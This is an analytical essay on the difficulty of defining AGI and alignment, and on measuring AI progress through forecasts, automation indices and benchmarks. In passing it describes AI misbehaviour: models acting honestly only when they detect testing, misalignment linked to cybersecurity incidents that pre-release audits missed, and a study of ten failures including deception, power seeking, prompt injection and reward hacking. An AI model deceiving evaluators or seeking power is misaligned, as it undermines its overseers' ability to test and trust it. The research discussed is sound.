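They make a similar argument about danger by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what it can change in the world. Power depends on what people let the system do. For example, an AI system might have enough knowledge to run a large medical trial, but it can't replace a medical researcher if we don't allow it to experiment on people.

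AGI is hard to define partly because people care about its effects but need to define it by the properties of a system, which are only loosely related to those effects. If the definition refers to effects, nobody can apply it until the system has spread through the economy. If it refers to how the system works inside, nobody knows how to observe that well enough. If it refers to test scores, developers will train for the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we could only meaningfully call a system AGI in retrospect.

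They go too far when they say that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave such a declaration financial consequences, although these came from the contract and not from the technology itself.

Slow adoption also limits economic growth more than it limits harm. AI has to reach thousands of hospitals to improve a country's health care, but one group can use it to break into computer networks without anyone else adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses have good reasons to supervise AI systems and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. That may be enough for most companies, but it won't stop someone who wants to cause damage.

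The best reply is that AI systems able to do AI research might help build better systems, which would then speed up the research further. Capabilities could jump inside one company long before the rest of the economy adopted the new systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because research also depends on computing power, money and data from the real world. But they admit they could be wrong and that the result might include sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it.

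They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility. A system might count as AGI and be far from able to improve itself, or it might be able to improve itself without counting as AGI. This seems right, since Einstein's theory and Pulitzer-winning novels both appear in tests of AGI, but neither shows whether a system can speed up AI research. The concession is therefore a reason to track the automation of research, for which some developers now set targets, rather than to bring back AGI as the milestone.

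### Two milestones fixed in advance

Metaculus has tried to define AGI precisely enough for people to stake their reputations on predicting when it will arrive. It poses an easier question and a harder one, each with four criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is an early version of the easier question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a March 2026 copy of the harder one, and another Longterm Wiki page summarizes that question's criteria.

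| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score an average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of academic questions (MMLU) |
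| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems (APPS) at the first attempt |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
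| Who can do it? | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

Winograd schemas are sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

A single system has to meet all four criteria for a question, so four separate programs under one name would not qualify. Under the easier question, the system should be able to do things such as discuss its SAT answers and report on its progress in the game.

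Metaculus's easier question originally asked about "Artificial General Intelligence", but Metaculus later retitled it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). A list of tasks that once defined AGI now defines only weakly general AI. This raised the bar for AGI mildly, but Metaculus made the change openly and before any system had officially met the criteria.

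According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion in the easier question except the Atari game. That is a reasonable summary of what AI systems can do, but it's harder to show that they have met the criteria as written.

The conversation criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest that last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The easier AGI question only asks for a test "of the type" that would have won, so Jones and Bergen's results might count, but someone would have to decide whether their games were similar enough to the Loebner contest.

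The SAT criterion requires a score that is no longer difficult for leading models, but a model that answered every question correctly could still fail it because of its training data. The criterion doesn't allow training on more than ten SAT exams, and the enormous amounts of text that leading models learn from probably include more than that. Outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish full lists of their training data.

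Somebody has to test a model on the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. Astra's success with the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model might manage it, but companies have little reason to spend time on a game from the 1980s. A bettor on the prediction market page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the requirement for a single system as reasons to bet against it. The two requirements could also interact. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to play chess could download a chess program. If a model did something similar for Montezuma's Revenge, people would disagree about whether one system had learned the game.

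The harder question has fewer of these problems with outdated wording, but its requirements are more demanding. Leading models now average above 90% on the academic questions. The two-hour conversation is much longer than any in Jones and Bergen's study, which also used only text. The model car task requires a robot with good hands, so a system could excel at every kind of office work and still not qualify.

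The early version of the easier question has a procedure for settling disputes, which most definitions of AGI lack. The person who wrote the question and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The question can also resolve without a public demonstration if developers state confidently and credibly that their system meets the criteria.

Once judges accept a system, the official date is the day somebody first publicly described it and its abilities, so that date could already have passed. In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a middle range of 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. A quarter of the probability fell before that range, which implies about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced. Some forecasters may not have updated an old forecast, but even a milestone with written criteria can apparently pass without people knowing.

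### How the wording changes the date

Sarma and colleagues report that when the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

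Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and human researchers checked and revised it.) But the survey asked when machines *could* do every occupation and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A likelier explanation is that the two phrases bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest exams and puzzles, while "every occupation" suggests plumbers, surgeons and judges.

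A year earlier, the same two questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, which were 13 and 48 years later than the new medians. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it will happen by a given year.

The medians from the survey and from Metaculus cover almost ninety years.

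| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question (October 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, solves Winograd schemas, does well on SAT mathematics and explores an Atari game | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question (October 2026) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers academic questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | 8 November 2030 |
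| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (2023) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The wording doesn't explain all of the differences between these forecasts. The survey is three years older than the Metaculus forecasts, and AI improved a lot in between. AI Impacts also surveyed published researchers, while anyone can join Metaculus. The fairest comparisons are between questions from the same source. The forecasts for the two survey questions are 69 years apart, and those for the two Metaculus questions are a little over three years apart.

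Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligent AI to arrive a median of 28.1 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that would be around January 2030, ten months before their date for the harder AGI question, which requires a system that can assemble a model Ferrari. Adding medians this way is only a rough calculation, and just 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the harder AGI question. Someone who read only the questions' titles would expect general AI to come before superintelligence. The forecast order makes more sense given the Ferrari requirement, because a system could be far better than people at intellectual work before robots can do skilled manual work.

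The change over time also depends on the question. Between late October 2025 and late October 2026, the median for the harder question moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. The median for the easier question moved only about six weeks earlier, from 17 October to 3 September 2027. Progress in AI may have made the harder criteria seem more achievable, while the easier question still depended partly on whether anyone would run and certify the tests.

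Forecasters can't yet learn much from their mistakes, because neither AGI question has resolved. The median forecast for the easier question was 18 October 2025 at one time and January 2026 at another, and both dates passed without a resolution. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad, since a median leaves half the probability on later dates, and the judges might still choose a system from before those dates. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no such record.

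Better wording would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive even when they have similar training, work at the same organizations, look at the same data, and use the same definition. They disagree about whether current methods will keep improving and how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

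## Are alignment and automated research as hard to define as AGI?

If AGI makes a poor milestone, it may help to track more specific goals. Two that matter a lot to AI companies are alignment, which roughly means getting an AI system to behave as it should, and the automation of AI research. Both do only slightly better than AGI on the four questions that separate the goal of beating a chess champion from the goal of building an AGI.

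| Goal | Is there a test? | Are its terms fixed? | Can we rank partial results? | Do the criteria stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an aligned AI system | Only for particular failures | No: the word has several rival meanings | Within one kind of failure | No: more capable systems fail in new ways |
| Automate AI research | Only for tasks with a score | No: it can mean anything from helping staff to replacing them | In part | No: people move to the work AI can't do |

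Recursive self-improvement is the most advanced stage of automated research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached this stage yet. Most of the disagreement is about how to describe the earlier stages.

### Three meanings of alignment

An aligned system could be one that follows instructions, one that acts on people's intentions, or one that has good values. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to delete all customer complaints more than a year old to free up storage. An assistant that follows instructions deletes them all. One that acts on the manager's intentions keeps the few that are still unresolved. One with good values objects to deleting several that describe the same dangerous fault in a product, even if the manager wants them gone.

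Researchers define alignment in different ways. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, called an AI system aligned with someone if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. By this definition, a system that misunderstands a request and does the wrong thing can still be aligned. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different targets for alignment, and that choosing among them is partly a moral question.

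Following instructions is the easiest of these to test. A computer can check whether an answer stays under 200 words, though passing a thousand such checks doesn't show what the system will do with an instruction nobody tried. To test whether a system acts on a person's intentions, the tester has to know what that person wanted, and often the person doesn't know exactly. Ethan Mollick had this trouble with his literature course. Testing for good values requires some agreement about which values are good.

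Behaviour on tests is also weak evidence of a system's motives. Two systems could give the same honest answers on every test, one because it is disposed to be honest and the other because it has worked out that it is being tested. Their scores would be identical, but testers can try to tell them apart by disguising the tests or looking inside the models.

Tests can miss even bad behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. These tests should catch the same problem next time, but they don't identify other situations Anthropic has failed to imagine. Behavioural tests therefore have the same weakness as Chollet's criterion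 for AGI, since they can show that a system isn't aligned but not that it is.

### Ten failures with a score

A research team can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing particular failures and measuring those, much as the organizers of CASP chose protein structure from all of biology. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for ten failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, they wanted to see whether AI agents could find ways to train the failures out of a model.

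| Failure | What counts as failing |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
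| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

The list mixes the rival meanings of alignment. In both a successful jailbreak and a successful prompt injection, the model follows an instruction. The study counts the jailbreak as a failure because the request was harmful, whereas in prompt injection the instruction came from the wrong source.

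For each failure, Chen and colleagues had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

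Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of its gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, as Goodhart's law would predict.

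The gains did carry over when there were several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains also held for models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is less solid. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably did well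 by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that extensive trial and error works when there is a score, but only weak evidence that the agents have better ideas than people.

A method could lower a model's score on a general ability by about ten points and still pass, because the tests were too small to distinguish such a drop from chance. Scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten cases suggests that some were real. The study classes instruction-following as a capability, but someone who thinks alignment means following instructions could say that the agents had made several models slightly less aligned.

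Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit covering all ten failures. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that audit, so the gap between the two versions of Opus may be wider in situations the audit doesn't include.

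People had already done the part of the job that is hard to define by choosing the failures, finding or building the benchmarks, and deciding what a perfect score was. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to failures that nobody has noticed yet, or to problems such as supervising a system whose work its supervisors can't check. They also didn't test whether the improvements persist after further training on other tasks.

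### Research without an answer key

In a 2025 essay on whether we can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work with a clear metric from conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking hard about the arguments. Much ordinary experimental science falls in between. Training a model to be less sycophantic has a clear metric. It is mostly conceptual work to determine whether a system that behaves well under supervision would still do so once it no longer needed its supervisors. An AI agent can improve at work with a clear metric by trying things and checking the score. In conceptual work, everyone might miss a persuasive mistake, which makes automating it risky as well as difficult.

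Good research is hard to recognize, even when it involves experiments, partly because its value takes time to appear. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it mainly on translation, and nobody reading it then could have checked what it would lead to. Novelty is also hard to grade, because an answer key can contain only what somebody already knows.

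Experts also disagree when they judge research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree about 25, then each has accepted 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected.

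This makes it easy to exaggerate what AI can do. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce that one without mentioning the other 19.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written them to review the agent's work. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model making predictions from tables of data has been given an unfamiliar kind of data. The agent couldn't look up the findings because they weren't public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

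The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra money for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted the outcome expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the reviewers' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, badly chosen tests. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a handful of ways to detect unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

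The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times, so we can't tell whether AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

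Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but both papers also broke an objective rule, the conference's page limit. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. The core team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, but stronger models have come out since.

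The collaborators couldn't agree on what had gone wrong, either. Some saw a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others a tendency to stick with an early idea. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a lack of consensus about what those words mean. The ability the study was designed to measure was also vaguely defined.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Such an intern works "under human direction" on "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled person a few days.

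The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" make this much easier to test than AGI. They also make OpenAI's announcement compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found. The agents in that study had to decide what was worth testing and when to give up, whereas OpenAI's researchers still make those decisions.

However, the definition doesn't set a required success rate or a limit on human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its agents' work on real tasks, excluding those with unclear outcomes, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the claim, since interns also need help, but the figure covers tasks of at most eight hours, not a few days.

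Much of OpenAI's other evidence is about how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for a day without making progress adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power.

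### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic reports how automated its AI research is as a percentage instead of announcing that it has passed a milestone. Its R&D Automation Index rates different parts of that research on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that level 0 means no AI involvement and level 5 means AI works entirely on its own. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

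In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic got these figures by examining internal records of its work, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own post on the index adds that its models made the ratings, so Claude was helping to grade how much work Claude does. The ratings may still be accurate, but the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on what counts as "most" of a task and as a "high-level" prompt. A small change in how a model applies those words could move a lot of work from one level to the other.

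The list of tasks also matters. Epoch AI found the standard American database of occupations much too broad, so it drew up a detailed list of what AI researchers do. OpenAI used that list to sort its agents' work and found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the work.

A rise in the index also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, done one step after another, and AI eliminates 26 of those days. The project still takes 74 days, so it goes only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, if the 26 days weren't delaying the project. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

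### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic has also used thresholds to judge how dangerous its models might be. One was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer helped answer that question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey inadequate. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have counted as saying no. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four changed or clarified their answers, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers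 took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field.

METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing anybody. People might still choose the direction while AI did everything else. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers this possibility. That threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress caused by AI, so that two years' worth of progress takes one.

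To apply it, Anthropic has to compare the actual rate of progress with the rate there would have been without AI's help:

acceleration due to AI = actual rate ÷ rate without AI

Only the first of these is observable. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index and now improve by 20. If nothing else had changed, AI would have doubled the pace. But if the company had also bought more chips and hired more people, and would have reached 16 points a year without AI, then AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.25 (20 ÷ 16). Comparing with the past pace can also understate AI's effect. If good ideas are getting harder to find and progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, then a steady 10 points a year is a twofold acceleration, even though the pace hasn't changed.

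A company could estimate the missing number by having some randomly chosen teams work without AI for several months. That would be expensive, and the teams would still benefit from what their colleagues discovered with AI. The word "sustained" adds a delay, because a company needs time to tell a lasting change from a good quarter.

The threshold for automated research is vague, but it is easier to use than AGI because a particular decision depends on it. Anthropic has said that if it becomes less confident that its model can't automate research, it will have to produce more comprehensive risk reports. It can do that without knowing exactly where the threshold is, as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it. Acting too early would mean some extra work. People arguing about whether AGI has arrived can't err on the side of caution in the same way, because they don't agree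 on what should happen if it has.

On the other hand, many people outside the companies can test a released model and dispute a claim that it is AGI. The evidence about automated research is mostly inside the company that makes the claim, and its interests can pull in either direction. OpenAI gains prestige by announcing that it has its research intern on time, while Anthropic avoids extra obligations by finding that a model is below a danger threshold. METR could review Anthropic's reasoning only by seeing unpublished material, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. (Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything.)

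Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could check Claude's ratings against the original records and run a fairer survey. To apply the twofold threshold, they would still have to estimate how fast Anthropic would be moving without Claude.

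## How can progress be measured when the goal is not agreed?

Companies, governments and forecasters want to know how fast AI is improving, even though they don't agree on the goal. Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is a proxy for some broader ability, such as reasoning or programming, but many benchmarks measure that ability less well than their names suggest.

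### How good are the proxies?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how the designers handled construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model removed irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

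| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, and only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition of what they measured. The lack of statistics also matters because a model that scores 74% on a 200-question test may be no better than one that scores 71%, since a gap that small could easily be luck.

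Some benchmark designers borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model performs with larger numbers, as Bean and colleagues point out.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because, in the 46 cases where two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. Still, the review shows that people who read a benchmark's paper often can't tell what a high score means. It leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

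### The short lives of two hard tests

FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that it passes automatic tests. Both benchmarks were hard for AI when they appeared, and neither stayed useful for long.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | SWE-bench Verified |
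|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2025 | August 2024 |
| Early score | About 5% (best system) | About 33% (GPT-4o) |
| Later score | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Flaws | Errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers | Faulty tests, and problems that models had seen in training |
| End | Epoch AI declared it saturated in September 2026 | OpenAI said in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well |

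A test reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 did so in fourteen months. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the first and last scores come from slightly different tests. This change can't explain much of the rise, because a score of 5% on the original set means two or three problems, and three out of 43 is still only 7%. Corrections to the answers could have added a little more.

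OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the one the test writers had in mind, a perfect programmer might score only about 84%. A model that had seen the expected solutions in training could score higher. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect memorized solutions rather than better programming.

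When a test saturates or turns out to be faulty, researchers write a harder one, and scores start again near zero, as they did with each version of ARC-AGI. These restarts make it impossible to read a long-term trend from the scores. Researchers have tried two ways to measure long-term progress without having to say where it will end.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

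score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope *α* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

The formula allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. On the easy test, an old model scores 50% and a middle model scores 88%. On the hard test, the middle model scores 50% and a new model scores 88%. Since σ(2) is about 88%, each model is 2 units above the one before it, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

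The comparison works only because the middle model was scored on both tests. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, leaving 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

The zero on this scale is arbitrary. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The size of a unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. Epoch AI's published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, but this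 doesn't mean that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5 either.

Differences between scores on the scale are more meaningful than ratios. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But no point on the scale corresponds to AGI, and equal increases needn't be equally useful. A small increase could turn a model that usually fails at a job into one that usually succeeds, while a larger increase further up the scale might make no practical difference.

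A single number also hides specialization. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. The choice of benchmarks affects the result as well. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same.

The index can help show whether progress has sped up, which is one problem in measuring automated research. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35. But when they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An apparent acceleration is therefore a reason to investigate further. Even if it were real, the index wouldn't show how much of it was due to AI, which is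 what Anthropic's twofold threshold concerns.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR's *time horizon* uses a unit that people can picture, which is the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

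*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and another is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

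For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles the one behind Epoch's index, but task difficulty comes from human working time instead of being estimated from AI scores.

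In 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so *β* × log(289/27) must equal log 4. With natural logarithms, *β* is 1.386 / 2.371, or about 0.585. The predicted chance of success on a one-hour task is then σ(0.585 × log(289/60)) = σ(0.92), or about 71%.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success for Claude Opus 4.5 |
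|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can rely on it only for tasks of less than half an hour, so its horizon of nearly five hours does not mean it could take over a morning's work. But it can complete some tasks much longer than its horizon.

The percentages describe groups of tasks better than individual ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 will therefore often get the same result when given the same task twice.

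### What can an hour stand for?

The horizon also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model that can do a job that takes a contractor five hours may therefore save a maintainer only 17 minutes to an hour. METR advises readers to imagine the person being timed as a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

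The tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer can score all of them, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, a common way to train models by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, for example when resources were limited or the environment kept changing. But models improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, so the trend may apply to more kinds of work than the absolute numbers do.

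METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI, mainly from which systems completed it, and compared this with the time people took. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes.

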